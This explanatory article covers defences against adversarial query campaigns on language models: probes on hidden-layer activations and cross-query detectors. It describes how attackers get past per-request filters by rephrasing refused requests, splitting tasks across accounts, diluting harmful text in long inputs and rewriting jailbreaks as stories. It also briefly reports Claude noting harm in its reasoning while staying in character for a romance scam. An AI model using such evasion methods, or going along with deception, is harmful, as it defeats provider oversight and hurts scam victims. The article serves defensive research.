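# Monitoring a model's hidden-layer activations across queries to detect adversarial campaigns

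## What a query campaign is, and why checking one request at a time can miss it

Companies that run large language models (providers), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, screen requests for misuse. The simplest screen checks whether answering each request, taken on its own, would do harm. An adversary can get past it by spreading the work over many requests that each look acceptable. A *query campaign* is a set of queries that someone sends for one adversarial purpose, from one account or many. Activation monitoring is one proposed way to find campaigns. The provider records some of the numbers the model computes internally while handling each request, then compares these records across requests and accounts.

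### From text to activations

A language model works on numbers, so a small program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each token has a starting list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The model passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, often dozens, and each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. The word "bank" starts with the same list in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", but after a few layers the two lists differ because the earlier words are different.

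In the standard design, layer ℓ computes this for the token at position t:

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + F(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

Here F is the layer's calculation, which stays fixed after training. The list h(ℓ, t) is an *activation*, and a layer is "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An *exchange* is one user request and the model's response. For illustration, a model with 60 layers and activations of 8,000 numbers each would compute 480 million of these numbers over an exchange of 1,000 tokens. The provider ordinarily has no use for them after the answer is complete.

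The provider can read a model's activations because it runs the model on machines it controls, and a few lines of code will copy them out. Customers cannot, because they reach the model only through a chat window or an API, the channel through which other people's software sends requests. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that commercial machine-learning APIs usually allow only input and output and hide the model's architecture and parameters. Security researchers call this black-box access. Activations therefore give the defender a signal that the attacker cannot inspect, although the attacker can still see which requests are refused and which accounts disappear. The defender loses this advantage when a model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model, read its activations, and query it without a provider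 seeing.

### Three kinds of campaign

When a model refuses a request, the user can reword it and try again. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an AI laboratory that did this to obtain Claude's reasoning, which the model writes before its answer and Anthropic tries to keep from competitors. The laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some got through, and the laboratory then used the techniques that worked in a much larger collection effort.

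A filter that checks one request at a time can stop almost every attempt and still fail against a persistent attacker. If it stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, about 12 out of 12,000 will succeed, and the chance that none does is roughly six in a million. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The evidence of a campaign is the long series of refusals and the thousands of wordings aimed at one target, which can be seen only by examining the queries together. A single refused request could come from curiosity or clumsy phrasing, and the request that finally works is necessarily one that the filter let through.

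In splitting, by contrast, the adversary cuts a harmful task into parts that look harmless, and never has to send the whole request. In the same report, Anthropic describes an operator who used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence-industry customers. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups, which the company calls "individually mundane". Their significance came from the combination of the goods, the buyer and a delivery route through a third country. The example is imperfect because some of the material was incriminating by itself. Anthropic also describes briefings to the operator's director that openly presented the scheme as a way round European trade controls.

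A dating-app fraud in the same report comes closer to the pure case, though the operator had not really split a task. The studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Its standing instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and according to Anthropic neither the deception nor the money-making was visible from inside any single exchange. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of such requests, like translating a text, modifying code or building a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. When a task is split, a monitor that checks one request at a time can't see how the parts fit together.

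An attacker can copy a model in bulk without sending any forbidden requests. In *model extraction*, the attacker collects a model's answers and trains a substitute on them; when the copy is a language model, this is usually called *distillation*. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal and is prevalent in many countries, according to the Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Providers object when a competitor does it covertly and against their terms of service. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives a sample prompt that any business might send, which casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens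 of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Volume, repetition and narrow focus show up only across many requests, so checking each request alone would miss them.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much detectors can miss when they judge each account separately. The study used real conversations from WildChat, a public log of chats with ChatGPT, and added 50 *colluding accounts* to each week's traffic. These accounts look separate but belong to one adversary. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, which matched the volume of typical users. When the queries were machine-written maths problems, detectors that judged each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual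 topics caught it in 93% of weeks, with false alarms in under 1% of weeks without a campaign. The group detector would probably do less well at a real provider, where colluders would be a far smaller share of accounts.

The same experiments show why a pattern across accounts is weaker evidence than it looks. Ordinary people coordinate without meaning to, which Khilar calls *benign coordination*. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. When harmless groups of three or ten accounts ran a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, the group detector flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillation.

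### The campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic described copying campaigns in two publications that year. The February post is entirely about them, while the September report covers distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. In February, the company alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

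The September report covers larger and more varied operations. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, this traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The report also describes a *relay*, in which Moonshot's customers sent requests to what they believed was Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of those requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, showed its customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

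OpenAI has since described a July campaign that it partly traced to people linked to Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports 16,000 requests in two days from more than 4,000 users, inside a network of over 15,000. The table below compares the volumes. The last column is simple division and assumes that each operator spread its traffic evenly.

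| Campaign, as alleged | Source | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Anthropic | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Anthropic | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot relay, 10 days | Anthropic | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | just under 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI, 2 days | Hindustan Times | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 2 |

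The February post gives no duration, so we can calculate only an average total of about 670 exchanges per account. This average hides large differences, because Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which is at least several thousand per account.

An account with 850 exchanges a day sends one about every 100 seconds around the clock. No person could keep that up, though a business's software might, and a limit on volume per account would at least flag the account. An account that sends six a day looks like an ordinary user. The requests in the relay also came from real customers with real problems, so relays are probably the hardest campaigns to separate from normal traffic.

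Anthropic tied the accounts together mostly through information about the requests rather than their content. In February it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and showed identical patterns and coordinated timing. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

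The Alibaba case is less clear. Every request carried a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this shared prompt let Anthropic attribute the activity to a single effort, and Khilar agrees. Anthropic's own report describes the prompt as the means of collecting the reasoning, and says the company generally finds such accounts through metadata and irregular activity. If the prompt did reveal the link between requests, the operators had made an elementary mistake, and plain text matching would have been enough to find that link.

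An account also doesn't reliably correspond to one person. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September, it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning accounts one by one does little against such networks. When Anthropic shut down the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Account bans are also common. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million on its Transparency Hub for January to June, for violations of every kind.

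All these attributions are allegations by companies with a commercial interest in the matter. The US government has endorsed the general charge; Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports a joint advisory in which three agencies named six Chinese companies. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims about Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime too. Anthropic has published totals and descriptions, but outsiders cannot check them against its logs. For designing a detector,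 whether the accounts really belonged together matters much more than which company was behind them, but the public has only the provider's claims as evidence for that grouping too.

### What activations might add

The hypothesis behind activation monitoring is that activations may show a shared purpose where the wording differs. The best reason to believe this is that a thousand rewordings of one refused request share little vocabulary, but each one that works has to make the model produce the same kind of answer. On this hypothesis, the requests' activations should become similar at some layer. The dating-app case offers a hint of this. In a small number of sampled exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Reasoning is text and not an activation, but the case shows that a model's processing can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in its answer.

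There is a strict limit on what to hope for. Activations follow from the text that the model processed, including its own answer, and from weights that are the same for everyone. Write P for the sender's purpose, X for the full text of an exchange and A for its activations. Information theory then gives

I(P; A) ≤ I(P; X)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down the other. In words, activations cannot contain anything about the sender's purpose that the full text lacks. They can only make it easier to find. The same bound holds for an *embedding*, a single vector that represents a text's meaning and usually comes from a separate, smaller model. So the contest between activations and embeddings is open in principle. Activations have the advantages that the provider has already computed them and that they come from the very model under attack.

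The limit matters most for split tasks and relays. When Claude looks up a supplier, its activations reflect that lookup and contain no information about what another account asked yesterday. A customer request forwarded by a relay produces the same activations as one sent directly, unless the relay adds text. In these cases, activations could help only through patterns across many exchanges, and those patterns may be faint.

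Other signals are already in use or easier to try than activations. Text matching finds a fixed prompt immediately but fails when the attacker varies it. Embeddings handle rewording better. On weeks of traffic not used in its design, Khilar's embedding monitor caught undisguised copying campaigns 86–100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Timing, payment and network data don't show what a query contains, but Anthropic relied mainly on them in its February cases. Attackers know this and try to disguise these signals. The first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case used residential internet addresses, disposable emails and virtual payment cards, and other operators have used keys stolen from legitimate customers.

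Anthropic also has classifiers for distillation, and IBTimes UK reports the company's early estimate that its newest safeguards cut the data harvested by 90–99%. The company has not published what those classifiers take as input, so outsiders can't tell whether they already use activations. A fair test of activation monitoring is therefore whether it catches campaigns that all these other signals miss, at the same false-alarm rate. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a large language model, and Khilar lists features taken from the attacked model itself among what the study did not test.

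## Scoring a single exchange from its activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations. It reduces the activations from one exchange to a single score, such as an estimate of how likely it is that the user wants help with a cyberattack. Google and Anthropic say they use probes on their models. A probe scores one exchange at a time, so it can't detect a campaign by itself. But comparing thousands of exchanges requires a compact record of each, and a probe's score is the simplest record to take from activations.

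### Training a probe

Training starts with examples that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that turn into attacks over several turns.

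The developer runs the model on every example and saves the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. A common explanation is that early layers mostly reflect individual words, while the last layers mostly reflect which token comes next. Developers try several layers and compare the results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers in Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then fell slowly, and they used layer 31. The Gemini researchers used the layer halfway through their model.

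The next step is to fit the weights. Write x(t) for the activation of token t at the chosen layer. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the token's score:

s(t) = w · x(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

A *mean-pooled linear probe* averages the scores of all n tokens, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a value between 0 and 1:

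p = σ( [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model itself, so that p is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones. The penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, and training minimizes the total. Confident mistakes add the most to the total. A harmful example with p = 0.5 adds about 0.7, while one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6.

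Finally, the developer picks a threshold τ, and the monitor flags any exchange with p above τ. This choice is separate from training, so the developer can make the same probe stricter by lowering τ or more lenient by raising τ.

Here is an invented example with activations of only two numbers, weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Token | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| steal | (2, 0) | 4 |
| her | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
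| password | (1.5, 0) | 3 |
| please | (0, 1) | −1 |

The scores average 1.5. Adding b gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags the request and one with a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

### Combining the token scores

Averaging works badly when the harmful part of a text is short and the rest is long. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, each scoring 4. The probe above gives this passage p = 0.95 on its own. If an attacker pastes it into 10,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring 0, the average falls from 4 to 0.02 and p falls to 0.273. The code without the passage would get 0.269. That difference is too small for a useful threshold, even though every harmful token still has a high score. The passage's effect on the average is proportional to its share of the text, so the attacker can dilute it as far as the model's input limit allows.

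One remedy keeps the token scores but replaces the average with a running one. The *exponential moving average* gives the newest token a fixed share α of the weight, and the probe reports the highest value the average ever reaches:

E(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · E(t − 1), with E(0) = 0

With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, four harmful tokens in a row raise E to 2, 3, 3.5 and then 3.75. The harmless code around them makes almost no difference. However, a few odd tokens anywhere in a harmless text can also raise the score.

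An *attention probe* learns which tokens matter. In the Gemini version, each activation first passes through a small neural network, which gives a shorter list y(t). The probe then uses two learned lists of weights, q and v, where q sets how much a token counts and v sets its score:

score = Σ a(t) · [v · y(t)], where a(t) = exp(q · y(t)) / Σ exp(q · y(i))

A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their scores. The weights a(t) sum to 1, so each head still computes an average, and a large number of harmless tokens can still dilute the harmful ones. If q · y(t) is 5 for each of the 50 harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, the harmful tokens get 43% of the total weight among 10,000 harmless tokens, which is enough to detect them, but less than 1% among 900,000.

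Attention probes seem at first to need the whole text again whenever a token arrives, since the denominator changes. They don't. Kramár and colleagues show that the provider can keep just the current average A and the running total Z for each head. When a new token comes with weight e and value u, the updates are

Z ← Z + e, then A ← A + (e / Z) · (u − A)

after which the provider can discard the activation. The monitor can therefore score a response while the model is still writing it.

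Kramár and colleagues also tried removing the average. Their *MultiMax* probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head h and adds these maxima together:

score = Σ over heads of max over t of [v_h · y(t)]

Adding harmless text doesn't lower the maximum token score, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm. For a text of 900,000 tokens, the chance is about 59%, assuming that errors on different tokens are independent.

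The *maximum of rolling means* is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each short window, ten tokens long by default in the Gemini study, and reports the highest:

m(t) = [a(t−9)u(t−9) + … + a(t)u(t)] / [a(t−9) + … + a(t)], score = max over t of m(t)

Here u(t) = v · y(t). With equal weights, a single stray token scoring 4 among nine zeros yields only 0.4, while a sustained harmful passage scoring 4 throughout yields 4. The learned weights can weaken this protection if they concentrate on the stray token.

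### The Gemini study

Google DeepMind tested these designs on one of its language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers wanted probes that learn from short prompts and still work on the more varied traffic that a deployed model receives. Training on long texts is possible but awkward because the activations don't fit in the machines' memory, and doing so made training 22 times as expensive.

The harmless test data included ordinary coding prompts and *hard negatives*, which are security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. It also included texts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which the team built by joining coding requests to public code. The team made long attacks by placing a harmful request at the beginning of such code, at the end, or just before the last code collection. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations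 that began innocently and became openly malicious.

Two further test sets contained *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For one set, the researchers applied published tricks to known attack prompts. For the other, which they call adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. An automated judge then checked that the story still produced an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. Without this check, a rewrite that had become harmless would have counted as a successful evasion.

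The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of short prompts. The average combined the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the *false negative rate*, the share of harmful cases that it misses. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The team weighted ordinary traffic so heavily because attacks are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

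The table gives the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for long texts and multi-turn conversations. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the data used to set the threshold. For the last row, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge whether the text was an attack.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
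|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

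The linear mean probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected, because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal. Attention probes in their usual form did too, but one trained on long texts missed only 1.34%. An attention probe can handle long texts if its weights become sharp enough, but training on short texts apparently doesn't force them to. The moving average caught almost every attack, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

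The team selected the maximum of rolling means for further work. Besides the results in the table, this probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.58% of short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2.41% of the published jailbreaks. It missed 42.46% of the story-like rewrites, while Flash missed 20.65%.

These rates depend on the weighting as well as on the probe. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. Under the earlier weighting, the same design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 39.38% of multi-turn attacks and 69.61% of the rewrites. A difference in miss rates alone between two monitors could therefore reflect different thresholds rather than better detection.

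Some of the test sets were also small. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a set of 61, so 11.48% probably means seven conversations. Of 2,147 long attacks, the team set aside 1,711 because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. Noise from such small samples could change the ranking of the best probes, but it doesn't explain the big differences in the table. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at designs based on maxima. Its final design was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe.

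The study also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a *cascade*, where a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a costlier classifier. The monitor accepts exchanges that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending more exchanges to Flash made the result worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The error bars overlap, however, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. It is also unclear what share of exchanges the best cascade sends to Flash, because Kramár and colleagues give 8% in their main account and about 3% in an appendix.

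They studied only requests, not the model's answers. They took activations from a single layer, whereas the probes in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ use every layer.

### What the results imply for campaigns

The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study are its closest match to a split task, but they are easier to detect. The model processes all the turns of a conversation as one text, so the activations at the last turn can reflect everything that came before. The conversations also end in an openly malicious request. A task split across accounts has neither feature. The selected probe misses 26.25% of attacks contained in one conversation, so it will probably miss a far larger share of the parts of a split attack.

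That figure doesn't estimate the miss rate for campaigns, and it may be too pessimistic even for conversations, because the probe had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from. Flash missed half as many of the same attacks, so the text contained at least some of the evidence the probe missed. Flash also raised more false alarms on harmless security conversations. More training examples might help the probe with long conversations, but they can't help it combine exchanges that it scores separately.

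A cascade has the same weakness. It sends exchanges with middling scores to a model that uses more compute, but someone who splits a task well produces exchanges with low scores, so that model never processes them.

Attackers have better prospects if they retry. In a separate experiment on 100 attack requests, Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model several turns to get past both the monitor and Gemini's own refusals, with feedback after each failure. Repeating the first step independently worked better than adapting to the feedback. With an improved attack prompt, 26% of single attempts succeeded. If a request had exactly that chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

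But the selected probe caught about 58% of the story-like rewrites, so ten such attempts would produce around six flags on average, which would be hard to dismiss if they came from one account in an afternoon. The provider could notice this pattern only if it kept the flags and could tell that the attempts belonged together. Bulk copying produces no such pattern, because a request for clear reasoning about a spreadsheet contains nothing for a cyberattack probe to detect.

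### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The best way to combine token scores depends on what the probe is for. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect *high-stakes* interactions, such as medical or investment advice, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences whether or not anyone means harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and label training examples, then tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

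On these data, the plain mean did nearly as well as attention, and both beat the maximum of rolling means. A third design, which weights each token by its own score, also did well. The researchers' explanation for the maximum's weaker result is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a maximum depends only on the few highest-scoring words. The datasets also contained nothing like the million-token texts on which averaging failed in the Gemini study. A maximum suits a cyberattack request buried in code because the request occupies only a small part of the text. The purpose behind a campaign seems to depend more on context, as stakes do, so the Gemini team's choice may not carry over.

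The best probes reached a mean *AUROC* above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. It is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tried as a classifier caught 55%. They conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, tolerating a false positive rate of 20–40%, and having a better classifier check the cases it flags.

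One cascade sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a second classifier, then averages the two scores. When the second classifier was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task, using it on 40% of cases worked as well as using it on all of them. Even second classifiers weaker than the probe improved the result, apparently because the two methods make different mistakes.

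Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also underrate the stakes of prompts promoting "responsible" money laundering. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, a small-scale example of dilution.

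Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of traffic the probe would face noticeably improved its results. Most outside researchers don't have the traffic that providers have, so published results may understate what a provider can achieve. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than to recognize high stakes in general. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels but often disagreed with each other.

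### Readable rules over activation patterns

A single score doesn't tell an investigator why the monitor raised an alarm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, split the problem into smaller pieces. They trained a detector for 23 *cognitive elements*, which are simple things a model may be doing or discussing, like making a threat, building trust or talking about taxes. Written rules then combine the elements. Their rule for a scam that impersonates a tax authority is just "threaten AND taxation". The rule for a romance scam has more parts:

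emotional engagement AND (an instruction such as buy, click or send, OR payment tools) AND (building trust OR posing as a human)

To train the detector, the researchers had a language model write a few hundred short texts for each element. They then told the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded activations from several neighbouring layers as it wrote. This instruction made the activations easier to classify than feeding in the text alone did. A small neural network learned to estimate, for every few tokens, the probability that each element was present. At run time, the system marks an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation, and checks the rules against these marks. Changing a rule requires no retraining if the detector already covers every element in the new version.

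Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. GAVEL's false positive rates were between 0 and 2% on harmless conversations about closely related topics. A classifier trained on activations from whole misuse categories had an average false positive rate of 7%, and 35% for phishing, so splitting each category into elements seems to have helped. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL when it screened the plain text. But when the researchers padded the conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate dropped to 12% for conversations that reinforce delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category.

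GAVEL's false positive rates look much worse on conversations that the researchers hadn't built for the test. It flagged 0.8% of dialogues from DialogueSum and 8.8% from UltraChat, both public datasets. The UltraChat rate is about one in eleven ordinary chats, which is too many for a provider to block. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, and a shared style may have made the main test easier. The rule for election propaganda, "create content AND electoral politics", would also cover a candidate's honest leaflet. And because each element of a rule needs to appear only once anywhere in the window, a long conversation is more likely to match a rule by accident.

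GAVEL's use of a window might also help detect campaigns. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic reported, the elements of the romance rule might have appeared in different exchanges, if they appeared at all. A rule's logic doesn't require its elements to come from one conversation, so a provider could in principle collect them over a week or across linked accounts. Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test this and leave better windows for long-term violations to future work. A wider window would also produce more accidental matches.

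### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini, and that these probes target help with cyberattacks. They don't give error rates for the live system or say what happens to users whose requests it flags. The results above come from experiments on one model and are only a rough guide to how the deployed version performs.

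Anthropic announced its own probes in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. In the company's post, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe probes that measure activations while the model generates a response, including new ones made specifically for cyber misuse. The Gemini study, by contrast, scored only requests. Anthropic's probes were meant to help its safeguards team find and respond to misuse. Carlini and colleagues write that the company "may" also block traffic in real time, and warn that this would create friction for legitimate security research. They give no error rates.

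Anthropic later used the same approach for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with stronger hacking abilities. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic used probe classifiers to monitor three categories of cyber use and restricted access to vetted partners. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safeguards.

By September, Anthropic had safeguards that stop a generally available model from performing certain tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable has additional protections in areas like biology and cybersecurity. False alarms remain a practical problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated on 6 October, offers verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer interruptions, but warns them that classifiers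 may still block permitted work. Those classifiers may not be probes, but the programme shows one way to handle the hard negatives that troubled every method in the Gemini study, which is to consider who is asking when the content of a request isn't enough to decide.

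## Comparing each query with earlier ones

To find a campaign, the provider must record queries and compare new ones with earlier ones. Security researchers call this *stateful detection*. They developed it mainly for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "traffic sign", and most of the evidence about it comes from work on those classifiers.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

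The monitor turns each query x into a vector v = E(x), a list of numbers chosen so that similar queries get similar lists. E can be a separate embedding model or a hidden layer of the model that answers the query. When a new query arrives, the monitor measures the distance from its vector v to every stored vector u:

‖v − u‖ = √[(v₁ − u₁)² + (v₂ − u₂)² + …]

It then averages the distances to the k nearest stored vectors, n(1) to n(k), and flags the query if the average is below a threshold τ:

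D(v) = [‖v − n(1)‖ + … + ‖v − n(k)‖] / k, flag if D(v) < τ

Here is an invented example with five stored vectors and two new queries, P at (2, 2) and Q at (5, 6).

| Stored vector | Distance to P | Distance to Q |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.6) | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| (2.3, 2.4) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| (1.4, 2) | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| (8, 2) | 6 | 5 |
| (2, 10) | 8 | 5 |

With k = 3, the average distance is 0.5 for P and about 4.8 for Q, so a monitor with τ = 1 flags only P. Averaging prevents a single repeat from raising an alarm. If the user had already sent Q once, its three smallest distances would be 0, 4.5 and 5, and their average of about 3.2 would still be above the threshold.

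### Long runs of near-identical images

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to find the right alteration by trial and error. Chen, Carlini and Wagner observed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that the usual methods send thousands of nearly identical images. These methods change the image in small steps, trying many random variations before each step to choose its direction.

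Their monitor keeps a separate history for each account and uses the rule above with k = 50. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, because a slight rotation changes most of them. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers. In training, they used pairs (a, a′) that show one image before and after a harmless change, such as a crop or a rotation, and pairs (b, c) of different images. Training minimises

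‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²)

The left-hand term pulls versions of the same image together. The right-hand term pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches m.

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The NES attack needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one adversarial example, and the monitor flagged it 6,377 times. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and was flagged 288 times. The monitor clears an account's history after each flag and needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in 51. It flagged both attacks at very close to that maximum rate.

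Both attacks still succeeded every time, since the monitor doesn't change the classifier's answers. The protection comes from closing the account after each flag, so an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to get a single picture misclassified. The researchers also tried disguising the NES queries by rotating, brightening or cropping each one, but every disguise still led to at least a hundred flags on average.

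The researchers set the false positive rate at 0.1% by choosing a threshold at which the monitor would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived in random order. Those images are mostly unrelated, so the figure doesn't cover a harmless user whose images resemble each other.

### Replacing distances with hashes

An attacker can avoid a per-account history by dividing the queries among many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compares each query with stored queries from all accounts. Comparing the images themselves would be far too slow. The researchers needed 23 minutes to compare one image with a million others from ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Blacklight instead uses *hashes*, short codes that are always the same for identical data and unrelated if the data differ at all.

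It works as follows:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Put the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, computing a hash at each position. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
3. Sort the hashes and keep the first 50 as the image's *fingerprint*.
4. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than T hashes with any stored fingerprint.

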